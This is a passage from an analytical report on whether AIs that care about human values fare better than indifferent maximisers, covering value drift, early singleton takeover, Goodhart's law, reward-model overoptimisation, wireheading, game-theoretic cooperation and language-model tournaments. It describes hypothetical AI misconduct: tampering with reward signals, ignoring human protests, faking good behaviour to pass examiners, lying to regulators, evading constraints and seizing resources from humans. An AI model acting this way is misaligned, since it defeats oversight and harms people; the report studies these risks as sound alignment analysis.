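These tests are useful, but they aren't equally informative. "Perfectly" is a very high standard, and an AI that fell short of it might have drifted towards anything, not just intelligence. Researchers could run the contests in the third test with simple agents, though the result would depend on which environments they chose. If anyone saw a singleton lock in a narrow goal, as in the last test, it would be too late to do much with the information.

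Neither Land's argument nor the 2026 essay favours human values. Land would be glad to see intelligence replace them. The essay says that its argument does not imply any love for humans, and that the end point, if there is one, is neither human morality nor paperclips. If they are right, selection would gradually remove a caring AI's concern for people, as well as the maximiser's concern for paperclips.

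### One early victory

A narrow goal doesn't have to survive endless competition if its owner wins early. A paperclip maximiser could gain a decisive lead, disarm everyone else and keep its goal from then on. The essay calls this the crux, and argues that such a singleton still needs intelligence to solve hard problems: repairing itself, watching for new threats and controlling its own descendants.

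That shows that a singleton must stay intelligent, but not that it must value intelligence for its own sake. If an AI used a tenth of its computing power to define "paperclip", a rival that didn't might overtake it, but a singleton has no rivals. It could still break up from within if some of its parts drifted and began to compete with the rest. Preventing this depends on how well it checks its parts, and a mind with any final goal has a reason to check them.

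An early victory could preserve care just as well. A caring AI that became a singleton could spend as long as it liked working out what "person" means. The goals that last may therefore be those of whoever wins first, which would make a small head start more important than any natural tendency of minds to drift toward particular goals.

### Can loose values bend without breaking?

When a mind rebuilds itself, human values may be more likely to survive than a goal like making paperclips. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), the anarchist writer William Gillis points out that people get through ontological crises remarkably well. Some despair or join a cult when their picture of the world collapses, but most carry on. Gillis thinks this is because we don't have a single, fixed goal. You want slightly different things before your morning coffee and after an argument with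 a friend, and you also have rough models of how other people think. When a new idea arrives, all these versions of you try to make sense of it, and you end up as a mixture of those that succeed.

Suppose a woman has always believed that God commands her to be honest, and she loses her faith. If obedience to God were her only reason for honesty, she would have no reason left to be honest. But she also dislikes being lied to, doesn't want to disappoint her sister, and has noticed that liars have to keep track of their lies. Her honesty will probably survive, although it may change slightly.

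Gillis concludes that any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A maximiser too rigid to give up paperclips would also be too rigid to make the discoveries it needed to take over, and he thinks we would probably see it coming and could destroy it. This seems too optimistic. An AI could learn quantum physics and keep using its old idea of a paperclip for everyday purposes, just as engineers build bridges without mentioning quantum fields. De Blanc's agent, whose goal was completely fixed, handled a small crisis without trouble.

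Gillis's argument is also less reassuring about human values than it first seems. People who survive a crisis by letting their values change may lose their original values. He acknowledges that a dangerous AI might first drift to some other goal, possibly a very alien one, and then consume the universe.

In "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the whole. If an AI kept everything we care about except our dislike of boredom, it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, an AI with many values has more ways to fail.

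The disagreement depends on whether the future can still be good if a caring AI loses a few of its values. Suppose the caring AI has 20 separate values, a paperclip maximiser has one, and each value has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rebuilding of the mind. After ten rebuildings, the maximiser has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its value. The caring AI has only a 13 per cent chance of keeping all 20 (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), but it can expect to keep about 18 and has practically no chance of losing them all. It is therefore safer than the maximiser if 18 values are enough for a good future, but in far more danger if losing any one ruins everything.

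Real values would fall somewhere in between. Losing the idea that other people's pain matters would probably ruin the future, but losing a taste for opera wouldn't. Failures would also be correlated, since a mistake about what a person is could damage fairness, friendship and compassion at once. Keeping spare copies of the values wouldn't help, because the AI would misread every copy in the same way.

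*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes the fragility of value more seriously than any other objection. It largely grants that the exact values of people in this century are fragile, but is less willing to grant that everything of value is, since other minds might produce understanding and beauty of their own. Perhaps they could, but an AI that replaced our values with new ones, however beautiful, would no longer be a caring AI in this report's sense.

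### Teaching a successor

An AI that builds a more capable successor must give it the right goal and check that it has done so. A simple goal is easier to write down. An AI with 20 values would also need to specify how to trade each one against the others, which means getting 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) right. An AI that cares about human values could avoid writing this out by copying the part of itself that judges outcomes, but a successor with a different design might not be able to use that part.

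A simple goal is less of an advantage when an AI checks whether its successor shares its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser watches its successor for a year. The successor builds factories and gathers steel, which it would do if it wanted paperclips, but also if it wanted staples or power. Because so many goals lead to the same early behaviour, neither the paperclip maximiser nor an AI that cares about human values could learn much about its successor's goals by watching. Both would need to look inside their successors, where one clear goal might be easier to find than 20 tangled ones.

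A caring AI has a further problem, because it shouldn't always want its successor's values to match its own. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard expected human values to keep evolving and thought it would be a catastrophe if AIs ran the world to serve our old ones. A caring AI built in 1700 might have faithfully protected its makers' views on slavery. Hibbard argued that an AI serving humanity should redefine its goal at regular intervals to keep up with what people want. An ordinary goal-directed agent wouldn't choose to do this, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, so Hibbard proposed building the updates into the AI's design. They would then happen whether or not its current goal favoured them.

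The AI would then need to know whose values to follow. If it counted everyone alive, it might be able to create new people who were easy to please, and Hibbard wanted to avoid giving it a motive to do that. He considered letting the people already counted decide, by consensus, who else should count as human. That stops the AI from adding members to suit itself, but each generation could still change the criteria slightly, and after a hundred generations the group might have very little in common with us.

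### A cleverer Gandhi

Land thought the story of Gandhi's pill avoided the hard case, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. If Gandhi refuses, Land says, he is trusting something above intelligence to tell him what to do, and those who refuse will lose to those who don't.

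But Gandhi has options besides taking the pill or refusing it. He could look for another way to become more intelligent that was less likely to change what he cares about. He could take a tenth of the pill and check the next morning whether he felt differently about killing. He could also ask a friend to take it first, though that would put the friend at risk. A caring AI could do most of this more easily than a person. It could keep its old version running, give a copy the improvement and compare the two versions' judgements on thousands of cases before deciding which should take over.

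All this takes time, and a rival that took every pill without checking it would be ahead for a while, but it would risk losing its own goals. Suppose each pill doubles an AI's intelligence and has a 5 per cent chance of replacing its final goal with something else. After 20 pills, the rival would be about a million times more intelligent, with a 36 per cent chance of still having its original goal. Land wouldn't count losing that goal as a loss, but a paperclip maximiser would, so it has as much reason as a caring AI to check each pill before taking it.

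## Do human values protect an agent from optimising too hard?

An AI that keeps its goal can still pursue it so hard that it causes a disaster. A hospital manager who wanted only shorter waiting lists could get them by turning patients away. If the manager also wanted patients to recover, they would have a reason not to. Human values might protect an agent from such disasters because we want many different things, and the more we have of one, the less we value getting more of it. For example, someone who has many friends but no food will want a meal more than another friend.

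If this is right, caring about human values could make an AI more effective, because an AI that cared only about making paperclips would keep repeating the hospital's mistake. But whether it counts as a mistake depends on who it harms.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control things. The usual version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote. A programmer could earn more by writing ten clumsy lines than two good ones, so lines of code became an even worse measure of useful work.

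Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A coach picks the tallest players, and some of them play badly |
| Extremal | The score leaves the range in which it tracked the goal | A wind gauge reads too low in a gale beyond its limits |
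| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it stands for | A teacher raises pupils' marks instead of teaching them |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Every inexact measure has the regressional kind, but it is often mild. For example, very tall people are still better at basketball than average. Garrabrant and Abram Demski's paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the extremal kind as more frightening. A measure may work well for years and then fail with little warning once an agent is powerful enough to push beyond familiar conditions.

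El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how bad the failure is depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. If thermometers are never off by more than a degree or two, the hottest of a million readings still comes from somewhere hot. But if one reading in 10,000 is off by 1,000 degrees, the hottest is almost certainly an error. Pushing such a measure higher may be useless or even harmful.

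### More training, worse answers

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly for a reward model's scores. Collecting enough human judgements would have been impractical, so they used one reward model in place of people and trained others to imitate it. They then used the imitations to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model. At first, the new answers also scored higher on the original reward model. With further optimisation, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the original's levelled off and then fell.

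Let d measure how far training has moved the language model from where it started. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score improved by about

d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on things like the size of the reward model. The improvement is greatest at about 37 per cent of the distance at which it disappears altogether.

Some newer methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far training can usefully go with a given amount of feedback. In place of people, they used a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The best achievable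 improvement grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the best achievable improvement by about 41 per cent.

In each of these experiments, "worse" means worse according to the measure used in place of people. The scores that the training was meant to raise did go up.

### What a goal leaves out

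*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose owner has told it about only some of the things she cares about. In one example, she runs a website and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of visitors' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Her utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her, is the sum of the four amounts. Visitors have limited attention, so the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best she can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

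Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, and variety and well-being each start at about 6.4, for a total of 18.8. The robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As it raises them, the total climbs to 20, which pleases the owner. But the robot continues until revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, which reduces the total to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a robot settles into a steady state, it leaves everything its goal omits at the lowest possible level. They also found conditions under which the owner's utility will eventually fall below any number she names. Roughly, each additional unit of anything she values must matter less to her or be harder to provide, and something the goal omits must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns therefore make an incomplete goal more dangerous to the person who set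 it, because the last units of what it omits are worth the most to her.

For example, someone might have 10 units to divide between two goods, x and y, with utility ln x + ln y. Moving a small amount from y to x gains her 1/x per unit and loses her 1/y, so she should stop when these are equal, at 5 and 5. An optimiser whose objective includes only x would keep going until all 10 units were in x.

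| x | y | Utility to someone who wants both | Utility to someone who wants only x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | About 0 | 2.3 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 | 2.3 |

As y approaches zero, the person who wants both loses without limit, while the one who wants only x keeps gaining slightly.

If x is paperclips and y is human welfare, the last row is a catastrophe for people but the best result in the table for a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser hasn't optimised too hard. By its standards, an even split would waste half the resources. Goodhart's law is about a gap between what someone wants and what they measure or ask for, and an agent that wants exactly what it is maximising has no such gap.

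Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted and could do little damage, but a superintelligent agent could do a great deal. They measure the catastrophe by the designer's preferences, so their argument gives us a strong reason not to build such an AI, but no reason to expect the AI to fail at its own goal.

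An AI could hurt people in the same way even if its makers tried to make it care about human values. *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes between what people truly value, the formal target their AI has, and the AI's current estimate of that target. As the AI learns more, its estimate gets closer to the target, which may still differ from what people value. Suppose the makers define the target as whatever human brains most want, and this turns out to be heroin. While the AI was still unsure about the target, it would listen when people told it to stop. Once it had scanned a brain, it would learn nothing more about the target from their protests, so it would have no reason to listen.

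### Hedging and gambling

Diminishing returns can be useful to an AI that is unsure what it should want. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot whose job is to stand on either the left or the right. It thinks the chance is 50.1 per cent for the left and 49.9 per cent for the right, and it can't find out which is correct. If every turn in the correct place is worth the same, it should stay on the left for ever, but if each turn there is worth slightly less than the last, it should keep switching between the two sides.

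If an AI has 10 units to divide between x and y, and returns are constant, a 50.1 per cent chance that only x matters is enough to justify putting all 10 into x. With logarithmic returns, the best split is 5.01 for x and 4.99 for y. An AI that was unsure about human values would do far less harm if it hedged like this, though only if the right values were among those it was considering. Armstrong thinks the hardest part is making sure that an AI doesn't treat the right values as unlikely just because they are complicated.

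Diminishing returns also discourage reckless bets. Suppose an AI with 100 galaxies can gamble them all, with an even chance of ending up with 250 or 10. An AI that values every galaxy equally will accept, because it can expect 130 on average. An AI with logarithmic utility will refuse, because it values the bet no more than having 50 galaxies for sure. If the first AI took ten such bets in a row, its average result would be about 1,400 galaxies, but with five wins and five losses it would have about a tenth of a galaxy. It would usually lose almost everything, even though it had chosen correctly by its own standards.

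This looks like a real advantage in durability, but it comes from the shape of the AI's utility function rather than from caring about people. A paperclip maximiser could value each extra paperclip less than the last, while Carlsmith's utilitarian could value every happy life equally and take the same bets as the first AI.

Even an AI that values every galaxy equally may be cautious while it is growing. If its wealth doubles every year, winning a bet that multiplies its wealth by 2.5 saves about a year and four months, while losing nine tenths of its wealth causes a delay of about three years and four months. At even odds, the bet sets the AI back by a year on average. The AI will refuse the bet if it expects to reach the same limit eventually whether it wins or loses, and mainly wants to get there sooner.

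### The best-looking plan

A paperclip maximiser can be wrong about which plan will produce paperclips, even though it can't be wrong to want them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the option that looks best is probably one the agent has overestimated.

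The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example, in which three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them are within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 1,000 worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 3.2.

The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse* describes an agent choosing among ten actions. Five are each worth 10 dollars, and the agent's estimates of their value are typically off by 2 dollars. The other five each lose 20 dollars, and the estimates are typically off by 100 dollars. An agent that trusts its estimates will choose one of the losing actions about nine times in ten.

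Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means adjusting each estimate towards what such options are usually worth. Suppose actions like these are worth about zero on average, with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. An estimate of 96 dollars with a typical error of 100 then shrinks to about 4 dollars, while an estimate of 12 dollars with a typical error of 2 hardly changes, so the agent now picks a good action.

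If an agent makes this adjustment correctly, considering more options can't lower the value it should expect by its own standards, apart from the effort of considering them. But the agent may misjudge how large its errors are, and a wide enough search will find the places where it is most overconfident. A superintelligence would presumably make smaller mistakes than we do, but it would also search through far more plans.

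Caring about people may make this problem worse, because welfare is harder to measure than paperclips. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans whose true results typically differ from the average by 10 per cent. If its estimates have typical errors of 1 per cent, the plan that looks best will really be about 32 per cent better than average. If the errors are 10 per cent, it will be only about 23 per cent better. But this would mainly affect the caring AI's choices about how to help people. When competing for land and energy, it could measure them as accurately as its rival.

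Having 20 values doesn't make an AI better at telling good plans from bad. An error about one value is unlikely to affect the rest, so the errors partly cancel when the AI adds up its values. But the real differences between plans partly cancel too, because the values are about different things. Taking several measurements of each value would help. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation. A paperclip maximiser could get the same benefit by counting its paperclips in several different ways.

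An AI that cares about human values can also learn about its mistakes from the people those mistakes hurt. This works only if the AI treats their complaints as evidence about whether it has achieved its goals, and only while people understand what it is doing.

### Cheating at its own goal

An AI might also score well by its own measure without achieving anything. Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe several ways this could happen to AIs that learn from rewards. An AI could take control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, or put itself in a "delusion box" that feeds it whatever observations it prefers. If the AI's goal is a high number in its reward register, neither is a mistake. It would probably still seek power, to stop anyone from resetting the register.

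An AI whose goal is about the world has a good reason not to tamper with its own measure of success. A paperclip maximiser that faked its count would end up with fewer paperclips, and a caring AI that faked its reports of human happiness would end up with fewer happy people. A goal about paperclips therefore protects an AI from tampering as well as a goal about people does. Human values might even make tampering more tempting, since one of the things people want is to feel good. Many people turn down heroin because they care about their families or their work, but others take it.

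An indifferent AI is in more danger from the systems that work for it. When it gives one of them a goal, it becomes the owner in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and can lose out in the same way. In the example with two goods, x might be the number of paperclips a factory makes this year and y the maintenance of its machines. A subordinate whose goal covered only x would let the machines fall apart. The maximiser would then get fewer paperclips in later years because its subordinate had over-optimised.

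Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies, and neither requires concern for people. The AI can tell its subordinates to leave everything outside their goal unchanged, or it can keep updating the goal. If the factory starts with 2 units going to output and 8 to maintenance, the AI should ask for more output, then change the instruction when the split reaches 5 and 5. Updating the goal works if the subordinates don't waste resources, don't resist new instructions and don't change things faster than the AI can respond.

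A paperclip maximiser would learn to be cautious about optimising too hard, because carelessness would lose it paperclips. An AI that cares about human values needs more of this caution, because an instruction could leave out more of what it values. It may also be more used to weighing one value against another, but any AI that runs a complicated industry gets plenty of practice at that.

### Values that steer the search

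Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to picture values as scores that an agent tries to maximise. He helped develop shard theory, which holds that a person's values are many separate influences on their decisions, called shards, each strengthened by experience in certain situations. A father's love for his daughter makes him think about her school and her health. He doesn't search every possible plan for the one that would most convince him she was happy. Such a search might lead him to have someone send him forged letters from her, a plan his love would make him reject if it occurred to him.

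On this view, an agent's values can be imperfect without causing a disaster, because the agent isn't looking for their flaws. It can also notice that some kinds of thinking are likely to mislead it and avoid them. A commenter on *Recursive Goodhart's Law* makes the related point that it's fine to write down an approximate summary of what you want, but risky to stick to it after your preferences have changed.

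The main objection is that a superintelligence would have to search hard to be useful. Plans for achieving what no human can are unlikely to come to mind naturally, and a search that goes far enough to find them may also find plans that exploit flaws in the agent's values. Critics of shard theory say they haven't seen a design for a superhuman agent that avoids this.

Searching less hard would reduce the danger, but the AI would tend to find worse plans. If its errors in judging plans follow a bell curve, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will on average beat a typical plan by about twice as much as the best-looking of ten. A rival that searched all 1,000 would have a considerable advantage, unless its measure of how good plans are was sometimes wildly wrong. A milder search also weakens the optimiser's curse without removing it, as a commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*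 points out.

Shard theory also doesn't favour an AI that cares about people over one that is indifferent to them. Turner's best-known example is an AI that values diamonds, and his argument that it wouldn't fool itself about diamonds doesn't cover how it would treat people. If its training had also taught it to value a worthless lookalike, it would fill the universe with both.

The theory may, however, change what sort of rival a caring AI should expect. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner says that getting an agent to settle on maximising a single quantity such as diamonds seems "extremely hard and anti-natural". If he is right, real AIs that are indifferent to human values will probably have many values too. They would hedge and compromise much as a caring AI does, but between values unrelated to humans.

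## Does caring make an AI a better partner?

Caring about people might also help an AI get others to cooperate with it. Few large plans succeed without help, and people are more willing to lend money or share secrets with someone they trust not to cheat them. If others find a caring AI easier to trust, they may offer it deals they wouldn't offer an indifferent one.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two AIs have each built a machine the other needs, and they agree to swap. They will never deal again, and no court can enforce the agreement. If both deliver, each gains 3 units. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one delivers, it gets nothing and the cheat gets 5. Each AI gains more by cheating whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other delivers and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Two selfish AIs will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, when they could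 have had 3. Game theorists call delivering "cooperating" and cheating "defecting".

### Scruples that pay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a purely self-interested agent should escape the dilemma by changing its character to become a "constrained maximiser", which cooperates with agents it recognises as having the same disposition and defects against cheats. As MacIntosh (1989) explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, such an agent gives up its best outcome, cheating a partner who cooperates, but can reach the second best, mutual cooperation, which an agent known to be a cheat can't.

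The economist Robert Frank made a similar case for emotions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) pointed out that blushing can embarrass you by revealing a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage when people need to trust you. He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, which treats emotions as commitments. A man can trust his business partner without a contract if he can tell that she would feel too guilty to cheat him.

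Both arguments depend on other people being able to see an agent's character. Humans aren't completely transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that we often predict each other well enough to count as "translucent". Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they sometimes have to deliberate in public.

### How good a judge of character?

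We can work out how translucent agents must be for honesty to pay. Let h be the share of honest agents in the population, and p the chance that an honest agent sees through a cheat. To keep the sums simple, assume that honest agents always recognise each other. An honest agent then gets 3 from another honest one. From a cheat it gets 1 if it sees through him and nothing if it doesn't, so its average payoff is

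3h + p(1 − h).

A cheat gets 5 when he fools an honest agent and 1 the rest of the time, so his average is

h(5 − 4p) + (1 − h).

Honesty pays better when

p > (1 + h) / (1 + 3h).

| Share of agents who are honest | How often they must see through a cheat |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | 50 per cent |
| Half | 60 per cent |
| One in ten | 85 per cent |
| One in a hundred | 98 per cent |

If honest agents misjudge each other as often as they misjudge cheats, the figure for a half-honest population rises to 68 per cent. Gauthier once suggested that honesty pays because only an honest agent has any chance of making and keeping an agreement. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this. The chance must be high enough to make up for the times when someone exploits the honest agent. All the players must also know how well the others can judge character, which is a demanding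 condition for strangers.

The required accuracy also depends on how much a cheat can gain. If nearly everyone is honest and cheating an honest partner yields T units instead of 5, honest agents do better than cheats only when p is above (T − 3)/(T − 1). This threshold is 98 per cent for T = 100 and 99.8 per cent for T = 1,000. A superintelligence that could seize a country by breaking one promise would face a temptation of this size, so its partners would need to judge its character almost perfectly.

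Another objection is that the other agents may be choosing their characters too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repaired Gauthier's calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but argued that the repaired version works only for a single rational agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. I also treated h as fixed. Among superintelligences, h might change with every deal as each one worked out what the others would become.

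### Programs that read each other

AIs might be far more transparent than people, because they could show each other their code. In this version of the dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and chooses a move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the basic solution to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The solution is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switched to a different program would get at most 1, because the other player's program would defect.

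In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs like this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy will make the other copy defect against it.

A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if the opponent were also simulating it, neither would ever finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution. The program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move it sees. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred levels on average, when one of them cooperates without simulating. Each level above copies that move,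 so both programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program loses out only 1 per cent of the time.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof instead. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that they cooperate, they would find it and cooperate, and the programs' own logic can prove this conditional statement, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows step by step. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the proof that both programs cooperate exists. The two programs needn't have identical code, and neither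 will cooperate with an opponent that defects.

None of these programs cares about anyone. A paperclip maximiser could submit FairBot as easily as a caring AI could, and would get the same 3 units. Transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

Real AIs would also be much harder to read than these programs, which are a few lines long. A modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and seeing them isn't enough to know what it will do. Its partner would also have to check that the AI was running the code the partner had read.

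### Language models in repeated games

Agents that can't inspect each other can still learn from experience if they meet repeatedly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the dilemma hundreds of times. Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. In the first tournament, the top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect.

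Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments that included language models. Most began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten traditional strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player played every other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Strategies that scored above average then gained copies from those that scored below, and the process continued through five phases. The language models made 31,949 decisions and gave a reason for each.

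The researchers varied q, the chance that a match would end after each round. Against an opponent that never forgives a defection, an agent that always cooperates can expect 3/q points, while an agent that always defects can expect 5 + (1 − q)/q. Always cooperating therefore has the higher expected score when q is below a half.

| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
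| 10 per cent | 30 | 14 |
| 25 per cent | 12 | 8 |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 5.3 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to these conditions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini didn't. When the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 85 per cent of the time and GPT 88 per cent. Gemini finished with the two copies it had started with, while GPT finished with three. At 25 per cent, neither model's number of copies changed. At 75 per cent, Gemini cooperated only 2 per cent of the time and grew to 16 copies, while GPT cooperated 96 per cent of the time and was extinct by the third phase. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting.

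In the last tournament, these two models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played against a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and another that plays at random. Claude cooperated 63 per cent of the time on the move after an opponent exploited it, GPT 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Each player began with four copies. Gemini and the estimating program finished with six each, Claude with five and GPT with three. Claude, the most forgiving model, therefore finished ahead of GPT but behind Gemini, the least forgiving. Gemini also cooperated 93 per cent of the time overall, its highest rate in any tournament, perhaps because most of its opponents could retaliate.

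This is weak evidence about caring. The prompts told every model to maximise its own score, so GPT's cooperation in the shortest games was bad play by that standard, whatever the reason for it. The models were small even for 2025, and the researchers ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies is hard to interpret. The collapse at 75 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it fits the payoffs, since cooperating with everyone is ruinous when partners can cheat and leave. But the winners also did badly against each other, because defectors get only 1 point a round from each other instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

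### Can an indifferent AI keep its word?

Gemini's behaviour suggests that an agent can cooperate a lot without being kind. An indifferent superintelligence could do the same whenever it expected to meet a partner again. For a one-time deal, it would need some way to commit itself to keeping its word.

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's writing supports two accounts of how an agent might do this. The agent could install a mechanism that forces it to cooperate whatever it wants at the time, such as a strong habit or a dead man's switch. Or it could change its preferences so that it wants to cooperate with others who have the same preference. An agent with the mechanism would gain by removing it once the other side has done its part. MacIntosh concludes that the mechanism would have to be permanent, and that an agent forced to cooperate this way would be acting irrationally by its own standards, even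 if installing the mechanism had been rational.

A superintelligence might be good at evading constraints on its own behaviour, so its partners would probably prefer it to change its goals. A paperclip maximiser, an AI that only wants to make paperclips, could agree to that. If valuing its promises brought it deals worth a million paperclips and keeping them lost it a thousand, it would make more paperclips by adding this value to its goals. It would then be honest and as reliable as any human, but it still wouldn't care whether humans exist.

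Conversely, a caring AI may not be honest. The vaccine developer that valued only welfare would lie to a regulator or break a promise to a rival to save lives. To the rival, an AI that will cheat to make people happy is no better than one that will cheat to make paperclips. Among equals, the valuable trait is keeping one's word, which an AI can do whether or not it cares about human welfare.

### Imitating good character

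An indifferent AI could also pretend to care. Blushing works as a signal because people can't easily control it, but an AI may have much more control over what it shows. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice. It might behave well today for many reasons that would no longer apply once it had far more options.

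Suppose one AI in ten cares about human values, and every caring AI passes a test of good behaviour. If indifferent AIs know what the examiners want and pass nine times in ten, an AI that passes has only an 11 per cent chance of being caring, up from 10 per cent before the test. If only one indifferent AI in a hundred could pass, the chance would be 92 per cent. A caring AI benefits from its character only if indifferent AIs rarely pass, and humans would find it hard to design such a test for a mind much cleverer than theirs. Another superintelligence might manage it, but it would be looking for honesty and might not mind whether its partner cared about humans.

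### Are humans worth keeping as partners?

So far, each side has had something the other wanted. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent AI would be unlikely to keep us alive for being useful or interesting, because it could almost always get what it wanted more efficiently without us. An AI that loved symmetry, for example, might value humans because we are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But it could get more symmetry by rearranging our atoms, or better wheels by turning our cities into factories.

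Even if an AI's taste required humans, it wouldn't need the ones now alive. It could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies wherever took the fewest resources. Farmers need chickens because nobody has a better way to make eggs, and the result has been cramped sheds and birds bred to grow so much breast meat that some can't walk. People who object do so because they care about chickens, and people can want eggs without caring about chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could likewise value truth or beauty without caring about us. Happy and free people are rarely the best means to another end, so an AI will keep us happy and free only if it cares about us.

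The argument is strongest for an AI that can already build whatever it likes. A new superintelligence might need people for some years to run power stations and make chips, so it would have reason to treat them well enough to keep them working. It would lose that reason as its robots improved.

A well-known reply from economists is that you can gain from trading even with someone who is worse than you at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with invented figures. A human uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI is better at making both, using 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

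But this only compares trading with leaving each other alone. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that, under the theorem, one side could still do better by killing the other and taking its property. In the example, trading saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the human's 10,000 joules would gain it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos for itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the principle didn't guarantee horses wouldn't go to the glue factory once there were cars. European colonists took most of Native Americans' land even though, as another contributor to the discussion of trade pointed out, the two groups traded plenty.

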